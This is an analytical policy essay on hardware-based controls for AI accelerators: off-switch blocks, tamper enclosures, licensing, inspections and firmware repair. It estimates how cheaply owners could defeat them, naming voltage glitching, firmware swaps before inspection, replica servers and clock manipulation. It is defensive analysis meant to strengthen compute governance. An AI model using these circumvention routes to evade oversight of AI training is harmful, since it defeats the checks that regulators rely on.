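The skeptic doesn't need all five premises. If someone finds an attack that is cheap to repeat across a uniform fleet of chips, the rule fails when regulators either miss the attack or can't do anything about it. Defenders of the rule have to show that the chips differ, that nobody will find a break, that each repeat is expensive, or that regulators can both notice an attack and respond to it.

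The argument largely succeeds against an offline license check on a large, uniform fleet whose owner is willing to break the rule openly. It is weakest against a rule about location, because an inspector can locate a chip without relying on any data from the chip itself.

### The chips are alike

This is true of today's accelerators, but designers could change it, at least in part. In *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute*, Petrie (2025) proposes scattering thousands of small security blocks across each accelerator. Each block would stop an essential piece of the chip's logic unless the block had recently received a valid license, so an attacker would have to defeat most of the blocks without damaging the circuits around them. Petrie suggests putting several block designs with different cryptography on the same chip, so that no single flaw would unlock the whole chip. The licensing authority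 could also use a different signing key for each batch of chips, to limit what a thief could do with one key.

Most of this variety is within each chip, and every chip of the same model has the same mixture. If an accelerator had four block designs, an attacker looking for a software route would need four flaws instead of one, but the same four would then work on every accelerator of that model. The first break would take much more work, but repeating it would take about as much as with a single design. Physical attacks would be harder to repeat, because thousands of blocks would require thousands of delicate edits on every chip. Separate keys make one batch differ from another, but they help only against theft of the authority's keys.

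### Someone will find a break

The main attacker that Petrie has in mind is a secret project with a budget of around $1 billion and a lot of hardware expertise, trying to unlock 10,000 chips or more. Nobody can say how likely such a project is to succeed in a given year, but it is easy to calculate how a yearly risk adds up. If p is the chance that someone finds a usable break in any one year, and L is the number of years for which the chips are worth freeing, then:

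chance of a break = 1 − (1 − p)^L

If the chance of a break is 20% each year, the chance of at least one break over five years is 67%. To keep the five-year chance down to 10%, the yearly chance would have to be about 2%.

An obvious objection is that some devices have gone unbroken for a long time. The lowest layer of the Xbox One's security lasted more than 12 years, and a device with a 20% risk of being broken each year would have only a 7% chance of lasting that long. This example was chosen because it lasted, but it does point to a problem with the formula. The formula treats each year's risk as independent, when the risk in every year depends on whether the same design has a flaw that people can find.

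Suppose half of all designs are sound and the other half have a 40% chance of breaking each year. The average risk in the first year is 20%, but the five-year risk is 46%, compared with 67% if every design had a 20% chance of breaking each year. After three years without a break, the chance that a design is sound rises from 50% to 82%, and its risk for the following year falls to about 7%. Surviving is therefore evidence of strength, though weaker evidence if owners keep their breaks secret. The yearly chance of a break may also rise over a chip's life as AI gets better at finding flaws.

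A regulator should therefore treat a break as likely but not certain over the life of a design. A rule that has to work for one year on a new chip is much more likely to hold than one that has to work for five.

### Repeating it is cheap

Let F be the first-break cost, m the repeat cost and N the number of chips the attacker frees. The total cost is F + mN, so:

cost per chip = F/N + m

If freeing a chip brings a benefit b, breaking pays when b is greater than F/N + m. Rearranged, this means:

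N > F / (b − m)

This holds only when b is greater than m. If m is at least b, the attacker makes no profit on any chip, so no fleet is large enough to make the attack profitable.

For illustration only, suppose developing the attack costs F = $20 million, each freed chip is worth b = $10,000 to the attacker, and there are N = 100,000 chips. If the attack is a program that costs $10 per chip to install, freeing all the chips costs $210 each, and the attack becomes profitable at about 2,000 chips. If it requires $15,000 of laboratory work per chip, the cost rises to $15,200 each, and the attack is unprofitable however many chips are freed.

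Raising m protects more than raising F, because a large owner spreads F over the whole fleet. If m stayed at $10, a manufacturer would have to make the first break cost about $1 billion to deter an owner of 100,000 chips. That is the entire budget of the secret project in Petrie's threat model. Raising m to $10,000 would deter owners of every size. Variety between chips helps only modestly. If the fleet consisted of four designs and each needed its own $20 million break, the same owner's cost would rise from $210 to $810 per chip.

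A high fixed cost F deters small owners, at least until somebody publishes or sells the attack. For an owner of 500 chips, the $10 attack costs $40,010 per chip once F is included, four times the benefit.

Defenders of device-level governance can reply that physical attacks are slow and expensive to repeat. Ansari considers them implausible at scale even for states, and Petrie's thousands of edits per chip would make them slower still. But this protects a large fleet only if the designers have also closed the software routes, because an attacker will choose whichever route is cheapest. Suppose a laboratory method costs $1 million to develop and $5,000 per chip, while a software attack costs $20 million to develop and $10 per chip. The laboratory method is then cheaper only for someone with fewer than about 3,800 chips. Making the chip twice as hard to open would not stop an owner of 100,000,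 who would use the software attack anyway.

The benefit b also varies a lot between rules. An owner who escapes a metering rule gains only the value of some unreported computing, and can keep using the chips lawfully if the attack is too expensive. An owner whose license has run out could recover the chip's full value. With b at $30,000, the attack with $15,000 of laboratory work becomes profitable at about 1,300 chips, although it was never profitable with b at $10,000. A stricter rule gives owners a stronger reason to break it, so the chip needs better protection.

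Ruined chips make the difference larger. If an attack destroys one chip in five, the owner loses one chip for every four freed. This loss adds $7,500 to m if the chips are $30,000 accelerators that still work under a metering rule, but almost nothing if they have already lost their licenses.

Petrie and Aarne set a similar standard for FlexHEG: circumvention should cost more than it is worth to most actors in most circumstances.

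### How many chips a violation needs

A low repeat cost matters only to someone who has to repeat the attack. Petrie and Aarne note that one compromised device might be enough to steal sensitive data, whereas escaping a license might require modifying thousands or millions of accelerators. A companion volume, *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Aarne and Petrie, 2025), adds cases in between. A few chips would be enough to run or fine-tune a forbidden model on a small scale, while developing one would take many.

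Parshall (2026), in *Detection of dark compute via grid-side power monitoring*, calculates that a training run of 10^27 operations would take about 20,000 H100s running continuously for two years. Smaller runs need proportionally fewer chips.

| Violation | Chips the attacker must free | Importance of the repeat cost |
|---|---|---|
| Stealing a model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model) | 1 | None |
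| Running or fine-tuning a forbidden model on a small scale | A few | Slight |
| Secret training run of 10^25 operations over two years | About 200 | Moderate |
| Secret training run of 10^26 operations over two years | About 2,000 | High |
| Secret training run of 10^27 operations over two years | About 20,000 | Very high |
| Escaping a license on a whole fleet | Thousands to millions | Decisive |

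The argument about class breaks is irrelevant to the theft of model weights, because the thief pays F + m only once. Even an attack that takes a month at a microscope would be enough, and the weights of a leading model could be worth far more than $20 million.

The middle of the table is more worrying for regulators. At a week of laboratory work per chip, ten technicians could free 200 accelerators in about five months. An attack that falls far short of a class break could therefore support a training run of 10^25 operations. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) points out that the computing needed for a dangerous capability may fall over time, which would let more actors violate an agreement. Attackers would also need to free fewer chips, so requiring a lot of work per chip would offer less protection.

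### Covert and open violators

Detecting a violation helps regulators most when the violator wants to avoid detection. *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (Shavit, 2023) uses the term "covert adversary" for a party that might benefit from breaking a rule but will do so only if it can still appear compliant. An open violator no longer cares whether it appears compliant. Appendix B of Petrie and Aarne's technical report applies this distinction to three settings.

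Under domestic regulation, an AI developer that breaks the rules is a covert violator. The company has to worry about whistleblowers, so it would probably tell only a few trusted employees. If inspections are random, it has to use methods that inspectors are unlikely to detect, or tamper with so few chips that it could plausibly report them lost. A firmware flaw would suit the company well because it could deny knowing about the flaw. Petrie and Aarne compare this to the Volkswagen emissions scandal, in which dozens of employees helped modify cars so that they wrongly passed emissions tests.

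A state that secretly violates a treaty also has to avoid detection, but it could assign hundreds of specialists to the work. It may also have helped design the chips, which would have given it a chance to plant a subtle weakness. Finally, a state might openly abandon a treaty whose rules the chips enforce, and would then no longer need secrecy.

Class breaks are particularly useful to covert violators because they require few people. Unlocking 100,000 accelerators by hand could keep 100 technicians busy for years, and any of them might talk. A handful of engineers could unlock the same fleet by installing a program.

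The two kinds of violator also call for different protection. Petrie and Aarne think evidence of tampering is enough for rules that only verify what an owner has done. Binding an owner who might later break the rule openly would require a chip that disables itself when someone tampers with it.

### Regulators will not notice in time

Inspectors don't have to examine a whole fleet to catch a covert violator. Suppose they choose n chips at random from a large fleet. If q is the share of chips that the owner has tampered with, and d is the chance that examining such a chip reveals the tampering, then:

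chance of catching at least one = 1 − (1 − dq)^n

If 5% of chips are in violation (q = 5%) and an inspection always detects a violation (d = 1), inspecting 59 random chips gives a 95% chance of finding at least one violation. This holds for a fleet of 10,000 chips or 10 million, as long as the share is the same. But a violator who needs a fixed number of chips can hide them more easily in a larger fleet. The 2,000 chips needed for a run of 10^26 operations are 2% of a fleet of 100,000, so inspectors would need to examine 149 chips for the same 95% chance. In a fleet of 10 million, they would need to examine about 15,000.

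Shavit worked out a scheme of this kind for AI training. Each chip would save a record of the model in its memory at random moments, about once every ten days, and inspectors would check the records on a sample of chips. They would need to inspect 771 chips a year to have a 90% chance of catching a run of about 10^25 operations by an owner of 100,000 H100s, or 60 chips a year for a run of about 10^26. Shavit estimated that policing runs of 10^25 operations worldwide, with ten million faster chips in use, would take about 232 inspectors, fewer than the 280 that the International Atomic Energy Agency had in 2021.

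These numbers are encouraging, but they depend on d. After a month of training, a chip that saves a record every ten days on average has a 95% chance of holding at least one. A firmware break that lets the owner switch off the recording reduces that chance to zero. Shavit accepts that owners with unlimited physical access can undermine a chip's attestation and firmware checks, and relies on inspectors to find the physical damage that most hardware attacks leave behind.

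A software break may leave no damage. The owner could load the modified code into memory that empties when the power goes off, or restore the genuine firmware before an inspection. The attacks that are cheapest to repeat therefore tend to be the hardest to detect. With q still at 5%, a 95% chance of success takes 119 inspections if d is 50%, 598 if d is 10%, and nearly 6,000 if d is 1%, while no number of inspections is enough if d is zero.

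For a class break, even these figures are probably too optimistic. The formula counts each chip as a new chance to spot the tampering, but the same program leaves the same traces on every chip, so a test that cannot detect it on one chip cannot detect it on the others. If there is a 50% chance that the inspectors' test can detect this kind of break at all, their chance of catching the owner cannot exceed 50%, whether they examine 59 chips or 59,000. Adding a different kind of test would help more than using the first on more chips.

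Owners can also deceive inspectors in cruder ways. A 2026 indictment alleges that three men affiliated with the server maker Super Micro hid smuggling to China by setting up non-working replica servers with copied labels and serial numbers, and that one of them posed as an assistant from a local law firm during the inspection (Avellar and Grunewald, 2026, *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports*). The Bureau of Industry and Security has a small budget and outdated technology, so it would struggle to make up for a low d with more visits.

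The best reply to the skeptic is evidence that doesn't come from the chip. Avellar and Grunewald propose picking serial numbers at random and giving the owner 24 to 48 hours to send those chips to a nearby US embassy or consulate. An owner can't use a firmware flaw to deliver a chip that is in another country. A smuggler might fly one back before the deadline, so they suggest requiring an established shipping company. Staff would also have to watch for replicas. But this checks only where a chip is, so an owner who had disabled the usage meters could restore the firmware and deliver every chip on time.

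Electricity use is harder to disguise. Parshall estimates that even 16 H100s, with cooling, draw about as much power as 20 American homes. If an owner split a run of 10^26 operations into sites of that size and hid each one inside a larger business, there would be about 130 sites among 235,000 possible hosts in the US. Around 2,600 random inspections a year would have a 95% chance of finding at least one site within two years, or about 6,700 if the owner favored very large hosts. The US workplace safety agency carries out about 30,000 inspections a year. Parshall's figures assume that inspectors always recognize a hidden site when they visit it. If they had only a 50% chance of recognizing it, the number of inspections needed would roughly double. A run of 10^25 operations would require between 24,000 and 40,000 inspections a year even if inspectors always recognized a site.

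This method looks for undeclared sites, so it would not reveal what freed chips were doing inside a registered data center. Research that Parshall cites suggests that a facility's power meter might reveal this, because training a model and ordinary use of it draw power in different patterns over time.

Regulators can deter a violator without being nearly certain of catching one. Parshall uses a standard result from the theory of inspections, in which a rational actor cheats only if:

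chance of being caught < gain / (gain + penalty)

If the owner of 100,000 chips now frees 5% of them with the $10 attack, spreading the $20 million over 5,000 chips brings the cost to $4,010 per chip and the gain to $5,990. If the penalty is losing each freed chip, worth $30,000, cheating stops paying when the chance of being caught reaches about 17%. Four inspections would reach that chance if d were 1. The calculation is less reassuring when a company or state expects a decisive advantage from a forbidden model, because the gain could far exceed any fine.

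Regulators also have to catch a forbidden training run before it finishes, because afterwards the developer can copy the model, and taking away the chips won't remove the copies. Shavit suggests inspecting continuously and looking for runs at a fraction of the forbidden size, which requires more inspections.

### They cannot repair the fleet

If the flaw is in firmware that the manufacturer can update, regulators may be able to force a repair. Aarne and Petrie propose firmware that expires, perhaps after a month in the earliest versions, and locks the chip if the owner hasn't installed a replacement. As with an expiring license, the method fails if the flaw lets the owner bypass the expiry check.

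Repairs can also create a political problem under a treaty. If several governments had to sign every update, a government that had secretly broken the security of its own chips could refuse to sign the next one. Everyone else's chips would lock when the old version expired, while its own kept running. Aarne and Petrie suggest letting some fraction of the governments extend the old version. But if that fraction were too small, a government could agree to a stricter update in public and secretly extend the old version for its own data centers.

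A flaw in the boot ROM remains until the owner replaces the chips. Petrie and Aarne estimate that adding new security hardware to the leading accelerators might take one to four years. They cite an estimate from the research institute Epoch AI that the older chips would then remain useful for frontier development for another 2.7 to 3.9 years. Fixing an existing boot ROM should be quicker than designing new hardware, but the old chips would remain useful for just as long.

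The skeptic's premise is weakest where regulators have authority over the building. Koopmanschap and Barten describe a regime in which every AI accelerator is in a monitored facility. If all the controls on the chips fail, the authorities can cut power to the whole site, and no flaw in a chip can prevent that. Doing so would also stop all lawful work there. Koopmanschap and Barten consider only technical feasibility, not legal, commercial or sovereignty objections.

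Regulators also have to know where the chips are. Koopmanschap and Barten cite Epoch AI's count of 20.2 million frontier AI chips worldwide, of which researchers had traced 15.7 million to the company that owns them. A regulator who knows a chip's owner may still not know which building it is in. A regulator could probably get a court order and shut down a registered data center in its own country within days, but the US could do little about smuggled accelerators in an unknown warehouse abroad.

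A state that openly breaks a treaty would not let inspectors near the switch. Other countries would then have to respond in some other way, and the time they had to do so would depend largely on the repeat cost. Aarne and Petrie explore this with a simple model of two rival powers deciding whether to stick to an AI agreement. Cooperation has a value of 1 and winning an AI race has a value of w, while losing the race or suffering a catastrophe has a value of 0. If c is the chance that a race ends in catastrophe, and v is the chance that the first side to defect would otherwise win, defecting pays when:

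w × (1 − c) × v > 1

With w = 1.5 and c = 10%, defecting is worthwhile only if v is above 74%. Under an agreement that only verifies compliance, the other side's chips are unrestricted, so it can join the race as soon as it detects the violation, which keeps v fairly close to 50%. Under an agreement that the chips enforce, a state that found a software break could free its whole fleet at once while its rival's chips were still locked, and v could be much higher. If the state had to tamper with each chip by hand, it would gain its advantage gradually, and its rival would have more time to react. The model probably makes defection look less tempting than it is, because it assumes that losing to a rival is as bad as a catastrophe, but the comparison between the two kinds of agreement doesn't depend on that assumption.

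## Chip designs that stop one break from spreading

Designers can limit how far a break spreads, but each protection works against only some kinds of attack. Giving every chip its own key limits the damage from a stolen key, but doesn't protect against a flaw in code that all the chips run. A sealed enclosure slows physical probing but not software attacks.

### Secrets that no two chips share

Caliptra is an open design for a root of trust that manufacturers can build into larger chips, including accelerators. Microsoft, AMD, Google and Nvidia founded the project in 2022. The specification from the CHIPS Alliance (2024), the industry group that hosts Caliptra's code, now lets manufacturers create each chip's root secret in two ways. Factory equipment can write a 512-bit random number into the chip's fuses, or the chip can generate the number itself.

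Generating the secret on the chip is safer than having factory equipment write it. The equipment could keep a list of the secrets it wrote, and whoever stole the list could impersonate the whole fleet. It could also write the same secret into many chips, by accident or on purpose. If the chip generates its own secret, the main remaining worry is a weak random number generator, which would be equally weak in every chip of the design and might let an attacker guess the secrets.

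Caliptra encrypts the root secret before storing it in fuses, so reading the fuses under a microscope yields only scrambled data. The decryption key can be the same in every chip of a design or unique to each chip. The CHIPS Alliance prefers a unique key from a physically unclonable function (PUF), a circuit that derives a secret from its own manufacturing variations. It tells manufacturers to assume that any secret built into the common design will be worthless within "a number of quarters." An attacker can read such a secret by destroying one chip, and nobody will notice that the chip is missing.

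Giving each chip its own secret limits the damage from a theft only if each secret takes a lot of work to extract. Every AMD Milan processor has its own seed, but one program could extract the seed from any of them. Caliptra is designed to prevent this by ensuring that firmware never handles the root secret. During startup, the hardware unscrambles the secret, derives the chip's identity key from it and immediately erases the secret. An attacker who took over the boot ROM could probably still make the chip sign false reports, but would find it much harder to copy the chip's identity to other machines.

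### Several implementations instead of one

Unique keys don't help if all the chips run the same flawed code. One remedy is for separate teams to build the same function in different ways. Petrie and Aarne suggest fitting each accelerator with guarantee processors from different manufacturers, running the same instructions on all of them and comparing the results. With three processors, the majority would decide, so an attacker would have to find flaws in two.

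Suppose each of three implementations has a 10% chance of containing an exploitable flaw. If the flaws are independent, the chance that at least two implementations have one is 2.8%. But separate teams work from the same specification, and a mistake there would appear in all three products. If the specification has a 3% chance of containing such a mistake, adding more implementations cannot bring the total risk below 3%.

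The extra implementations also cost money, need auditing, and can introduce bugs of their own. If every implementation must approve before the chip runs, a bug in any of them could stop an honest owner's chips. With a 1% chance of such a bug in each, four implementations would raise the risk to about 4%.

In *Caliptra 2.1*, Bryankel (2025) makes Microsoft's case for the opposite approach, in which the whole industry hardens one design instead of maintaining many inconsistent ones. The CHIPS Alliance accordingly wants manufacturers to adopt Caliptra's code unchanged. The argument for a shared design is good because skilled auditors are scarce. But a flaw they miss could affect chips from several competing companies at once, as the EDK II flaw did in servers.

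A second implementation is most valuable for logic that nobody can update, such as a boot ROM. For updatable firmware, one well-audited version that is patched quickly is probably a better use of the money.

Variety helps only if the attacker has to beat every version. If four manufacturers each sell accelerators with a different root of trust, someone who needs 2,000 chips for a secret training run can buy the accelerator whose root of trust is weakest.

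### Thousands of off-switches on one chip

Petrie's embedded off-switches put many implementations of the license check on the same chip and require an attacker to beat most or all of them. Each of the thousands of security blocks goes through the same cycle:

1. When the chip powers on, the block's usage allowance is zero, and the piece of essential logic it controls will not work.
2. The block generates a nonce, a 128-bit random number that it will use only once. The chip collects the nonces from all the blocks, and the owner sends them to the licensing authority.
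3. The authority signs each nonce with its private key. The signed nonce is the license.
4. The block checks the signature against the authority's public key, which the manufacturer has wired into the circuit. If the signature is valid and matches the current nonce, the block adds a fixed amount to its allowance.
5. Each operation reduces the allowance by one. When it reaches zero, the logic stops until a new license arrives.

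The nonce stops an owner from reusing an old license, because the old license contains a different number. The chip holds no key worth stealing, since a public key can only check licenses, not create them. The essential logic can be as simple as a switch that sends data left or right. One dead switch makes the results wrong, so an attacker has to defeat nearly all the blocks. A chip could probably still work without a few of them, since manufacturers sell GPUs with some faulty sections turned off.

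This design is very hard to defeat by circuit editing. Suppose a chip has 10,000 blocks, and an operator with an ion beam needs ten minutes to bypass each one. Bypassing them all would take almost 1,700 hours. Even if 99.9% of the edits did no damage, only about one chip in 22,000 would survive all 10,000. Petrie adds that the most common ion beam tools cannot resolve features as small as those on leading accelerators.

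Voltage attacks are a more serious threat than the number of blocks suggests. A single dip in the supply voltage can reach all of the thousands of separate circuits that Petrie argues an attacker would have to disturb. A block that wrongly accepts a license keeps its allowance until it does some work, so an attacker could leave the chip idle and unlock the blocks a few at a time. If each dip unlocked 2.5% of the blocks that were still locked, the success rate that Kesenheimer reported for a whole RP2350 chip, about 360 dips would leave only one of 10,000 locked. Randomizing the timing of the checks, as Petrie proposes, might cut the rate to 0.1%, but a script could still deliver the 9,200 or so dips needed in a few hours.

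Petrie's other defense, which is more important here, is a detector in each block that would reset the allowance to zero when it sensed a disturbance. This would stop the attacker from accumulating unlocked blocks. The detectors would have to be reliable, and Raspberry Pi overestimated how reliable its own were. Nobody has tested any of this on an accelerator, where the power supply may be much harder to disturb precisely.

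### Whether the blocks are too small

Petrie allows about 40,000 transistors per block. A compact circuit for checking signatures uses 9,000 logic gates, or about 36,000 transistors, which leaves about 4,000 for everything else. Ansari says this budget "appears tight" once designers add glitch detectors and protection against side-channel attacks, because these defenses take up a lot of space in smartcards and payment terminals.

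The objection is only partly right. Petrie's main block holds no secrets, so it doesn't need protection against side-channel attacks, which recover secrets, but it does need glitch detectors. Petrie also proposes some blocks that use secret keys, in case quantum computers break the signature method, and those would need both.

Blocks five times as large would still be affordable. 10,000 of them would use 2 billion of an H100's 80 billion transistors, or 2.5% instead of 0.5%. Petrie and Aarne guess that owners would ordinarily tolerate a cost increase of 1% to 2%, or 5% if regulations required it. A full root of trust would be far too big to copy 10,000 times. Bryankel puts one such design, Caliptra, at 1,640,145 gates, so 10,000 copies would take up about four-fifths of an H100.

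### One flaw in 10,000 identical blocks

If the block's design had a logical flaw, all ten thousand copies would share it. If the circuit accepted a malformed signature, for example, the owner could send that same signature to every block on every chip. In 2022 Oracle fixed a flaw of this kind in Java, which had been accepting signatures made up entirely of zeros. A flaw in Petrie's blocks would be worse because it would be in the wiring, where no update could fix it.

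Petrie's mix of block designs is meant to guard against this. It would include blocks with other signature methods, and blocks that replace the random nonce with a stored counter in case someone found a way to make the random number generators repeat. One kind would use no cryptography. It would hold 10,000 secret bits that the authority also had on file, and each monthly license would have to supply 50 of them, chosen by the nonce. After about 100 licenses, an eavesdropper would know at most half the bits and would have to guess around 25 for each new license. With a one-second delay per guess, trying every combination would take about a year.

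Blocks that hold secrets carry a risk that the main design avoids, because the authority has to keep a copy of every secret, and a thief who stole that database could unlock all of these blocks. Mixing them with blocks that use public keys limits the damage, since the thief would still have to defeat the public-key blocks.

The simplest protection against a shared flaw is probably the small size of the main block. Engineers can examine 9,000 gates much more thoroughly than 1.6 million, and may be able to prove mathematically that the circuit accepts only valid signatures.

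### Sealed enclosures

FlexHEG puts all of its physical protection into one barrier around the accelerator, its memory and the guarantee processor. Ansari notes that one barrier is easier to harden than thousands of exposed blocks, but that the guarantee processor becomes a single point of failure.

A tamper-evident barrier is the easiest kind to build. Petrie and Aarne suggest adapting the seals and cameras that inspectors use to monitor nuclear material. They think this would take two to ten person-years. Some Cold War seals were apparently breakable, but breaking and restoring thousands without anyone noticing would be much harder than defeating one.

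A tamper-responsive enclosure reacts to tampering without waiting for an inspector. Fine conductors run through its walls, and a circuit continuously measures their resistance or capacitance, which changes if someone drills or cuts into the walls. Other sensors watch for lasers, radiation, voltage disturbances and sudden changes in temperature. A battery keeps them running when the power is off.

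*Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) describes two levels of response to tampering. The system could erase the chip's secrets, including the key that signs its reports, or erase them and also blow microscopic fuses to disable the accelerator permanently. Erasing the key is enough for a reporting rule, because the opened chip can no longer pass for a compliant one. A rule that restricts use also requires the accelerator to stop working. Dalrymple (2025), one of the concept's developers, calls this requirement "fail bricked" in the talk *flexHEG*.

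Petrie and Aarne list several ways to destroy a chip. Designers could fairly easily equip existing accelerators with capacitors that release a damaging surge of voltage. Thousands or millions of one-time switches inside the chip would be more thorough, but only the chip's designer could add them. The most experimental option is a layer of nanothermite, which burns intensely when ignited. With any of these methods, false alarms would be expensive. If 0.1% of a fleet of 100,000 accelerators self-destructed by mistake each year, the owner would lose 100 chips, worth $3 million in total.

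A PUF can also be part of the enclosure. The device measures the electrical properties of a mesh in the walls and turns them into a secret key. Like GPU fingerprinting, this relies on slight manufacturing variations between units. Cutting the mesh changes the measurements, so the device can no longer produce the key. The design doesn't need a battery, but deriving the key may take seconds, while active sensors can respond in milliseconds. An attacker might also be able to read the key from wires and registers while the device is using it.

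Petrie and Aarne point out a more basic weakness, which is that losing the key disables an accelerator only if it needs something the key decrypts, such as its firmware. But the firmware is the same on every device, so an attacker who obtained one decrypted copy, perhaps from one dishonest employee of the manufacturer, could load it onto any accelerator after opening the enclosure. The PUF would still stop opened devices from signing valid reports, but not from computing. To avoid this, designers would have to make each accelerator depend on data that no other accelerator can use and nobody can recreate, or have the tamper response destroy the chip.

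Enclosures make physical attacks harder to repeat, and they would block memory interposers like the one in TEE.fail if the memory was inside the enclosure. They don't protect against flaws in shared code, because an owner can still send malicious input through the ordinary data connections. A blind spot in the sensors would also be in the same place on every enclosure, so after the first successful attack, technicians could repeat it by following a set procedure.

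### Enclosing one chip or a whole rack

Accelerators produce a lot of heat, up to 1,200 watts for Nvidia's B200, which has to get through the barrier. If the barrier sits between the chip and its cooler, it must be very thin and conduct heat well. If the cooler is inside, the enclosure needs openings for air or liquid, and a probe could get in through any of them. Petrie and Aarne suggest forcing the air through metal-coated foam that leaves no straight path to the chip. Liquid could instead circulate in a closed loop inside the enclosure and pass its heat to a second loop outside.

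A larger enclosure is easier to design because it can match the standard dimensions of a server rack, such as Nvidia's NVL72, which holds 72 accelerators, and doesn't have to fit closely around any particular chip. But it needs repairs more often. When Meta trained Llama 3 on 16,000 H100s for 54 days, it had 466 interruptions and traced 78% of the unexpected ones to hardware. That is at most about 360 hardware faults, or one for every six or seven accelerators per year.

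The table applies this rate to a fleet of 100,000 accelerators, with the illustrative assumption that a skilled person needs one 40-hour week to defeat each enclosure.

| | One chip per enclosure | 72 chips per enclosure |
|---|---|---|
| Enclosures in the fleet | 100,000 | About 1,390 |
| Hardware faults per enclosure | One every six or seven years | About 11 a year |
| Work per chip freed | 40 hours | About 33 minutes |
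| Work to free the whole fleet | About 2,000 working years | About 28 working years |

With rack-sized enclosures, ten people could unlock every chip in the fleet in less than three years, which makes an attack that was too slow against individual chips practical. To give the same protection, a rack would need to be much harder to open than a single chip, but its larger surface leaves more room for mistakes.

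Repairs are also a problem, because every authorized opening is an opportunity to tamper. Some faults would not require opening the enclosure, because they would be outside it or would disappear after a restart. For other faults, the operator could seal spare accelerators inside and leave the broken ones in place. Petrie and Aarne think this would suit the NVL72, where all the accelerators connect through central switches. It would suit Google's TPUs less well, because they connect in a grid and a dead chip leaves a gap. Designers can also combine the two approaches, using a small barrier on each chip to make it expensive to repeat an attack and a larger one around the rack to keep tools away.

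### How expiry forces a repair

None of these designs can rule out a break, so a regulator also needs a way to recover from one. Rollback protection and expiring licenses work best together for this. In the scheme that Petrie and Aarne describe, every license specifies the oldest firmware version it permits. The next license can therefore require repaired firmware, and chips without it stop working when their current license expires.

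Rollback protection then keeps the owner from returning to the flawed version. In Caliptra, each firmware release carries a security version number, and fuses in the chip record the lowest number it will accept. Blowing another fuse permanently raises that minimum. Caliptra rejects firmware below the minimum even if the manufacturer's signature on it is valid. The counter has room for at least 64 increases, enough for just over five years at one a month.

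Caliptra's designers had cooperative owners in mind, and some of its features would need to change to suit a regulator. A manufacturer can disable rollback protection, though a verifier can see this in the chip's reports. Caliptra also supports a second firmware signature from the chip's owner, which prevents anyone from installing an update without the owner's consent. This protects a cloud company from its suppliers, but it would also let an owner block a repair. A regulator could hold the second key instead.

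Caliptra also keeps a record of every version of its firmware that has run since the last full restart, and later firmware cannot erase it. A verifier can learn that a chip briefly ran a flawed version, even if the chip is running a sound one now. But a full restart clears the record, so an owner could run the flawed firmware for a month, switch the machine off and on, and present a clean record.

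Expiry works as long as the flaw is somewhere other than the license check. If the flaw is in the firmware that counts computations, and separate hardware checks the license, the owner can falsify the counts only until the license runs out. There are other ways to lose this leverage:

- The owner stops or slows the clock that measures the license period. A counter of the chip's own operations is harder to stop, but an owner could leave chips idle and save up the unused time.
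- The authority relies on the chip's own report of its firmware version, and the owner has a stolen key that can sign a false one. Petrie's blocks have this weakness because they check only the license, not the firmware.
- Someone steals the authority's signing key and issues licenses without the new requirement.

Petrie and Aarne discuss another exception, which regulators might create deliberately. To reassure owners that nobody could ever shut their chips down completely, the chips could include a basic set of rules that always lets them run at reduced speed. If those permanent rules had a security flaw, no expiry date could force owners to replace them.

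With shorter licenses, repairs take effect sooner, but the whole fleet depends more on the licensing service. Petrie suggests licenses that last for days, so operators have time to restore a broken connection. Data centers cut off from the internet could receive licenses through a data diode, a link that physically allows data to travel in only one direction. Petrie's blocks also need to send out their nonces, about 160 kilobytes for 10,000 blocks, which may worry owners who want no data to leave the building.

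No license or rollback counter is reliable against an owner who has physically broken the chip's security. The CHIPS Alliance acknowledges that a physical attacker "can trivially nullify any recovery or update capabilities, no matter where implemented."

### Splitting the power to sign

A single signing key can unlock the whole fleet, so Petrie and Aarne propose dividing signing authority among several parties. Each chip would hold n public keys and accept an update only if at least k different signers had validly signed it. Important changes could require more signatures than small adjustments.

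The choice of k trades off the risk of theft against the risk of obstruction. Suppose there are five signers, each with a 5% chance of having its key stolen and a 5% chance of refusing to sign an urgent repair.

| Signatures needed | Chance that thieves can sign | Chance that a repair is blocked |
|---|---|---|
| 1 of 5 | 23% | Almost none |
| 3 of 5 | 0.1% | 0.1% |
| 5 of 5 | Almost none | 23% |

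Requiring three signatures looks best, but the figures were calculated as if the signers were independent. Five agencies that kept their keys in the same model of security device could lose them all to one flaw, and allied governments might all refuse to sign together. Splitting the authority also doesn't protect against a mistake in the code that counts the signatures, and every chip would share that mistake.

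### Replaceable security modules

If the security hardware were on a separate card, a regulator could recover from a permanent flaw in it by having the card replaced. One candidate is the plug-in management module that many servers already have. A new card would cost far less than a $30,000 accelerator and arrive much sooner than a new generation of chips.

The card is not on the main path for data, so an owner may be able to feed it false readings. Petrie and Aarne prefer the network card, because accelerators in different servers have to exchange data through it. A rule enforced there would be harder to avoid in a large training run, but it would have less effect on work that fits in one server.

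In either case, the accelerator must not run without an approved card. The logic that enforces this is in the accelerator itself, so the owner can't replace it and a flaw in it would again be permanent. Replaceable modules also conflict with sealed enclosures, because a card outside the enclosure is exposed to tampering and a card inside can't be replaced without opening the seal.

### Open and verified roots of trust

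The best protection against a flaw in permanent logic is to find it before production, and open designs let outsiders help with the search. OpenTitan, which Google and its partners have developed over seven years, is an open root of trust that began as a separate chip. Google's *OpenTitan shipping in production* (2026) announced in March that the chip was in Chromebooks on sale to the public. It reported that more than 40,000 tests run every night, exercising over 90% of the design. This coverage is reassuring, but a test can exercise a piece of logic without trying an input that breaks it.

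The German research institute Fraunhofer AISEC attacked OpenTitan chips with lasers, electromagnetic pulses and side-channel measurements. Its *Laboratory Security Evaluation of the OpenTitan Silicon Root of Trust* describes the tests and the tools other laboratories can use to repeat them. The paper gives no attack times or success rates, so it doesn't show how expensive an attack would be to repeat. According to the institute's *Independent evaluation of the world's first open-source silicon Root of Trust (RoT)*, the results led to several hardening measures for future production runs. Any that change the circuitry can't be applied to the chips already in Chromebooks.

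Formal verification goes further than testing by proving that a design has a stated property for every possible input. Dalrymple expects AI to make such proofs much cheaper, and cites a project by the US defense research agency DARPA, which ran from 2013 to 2017, as proof that software can be completely free of exploitable bugs. This last claim is too strong, because a proof covers only the properties that somebody thought to state. It also assumes that the hardware works as described, and a voltage attack breaks that assumption. Dalrymple accepts that security against physical attacks is less clearly achievable. Still, a proof that the license check accepts only valid signatures would remove one of the cheapest routes to a class break.

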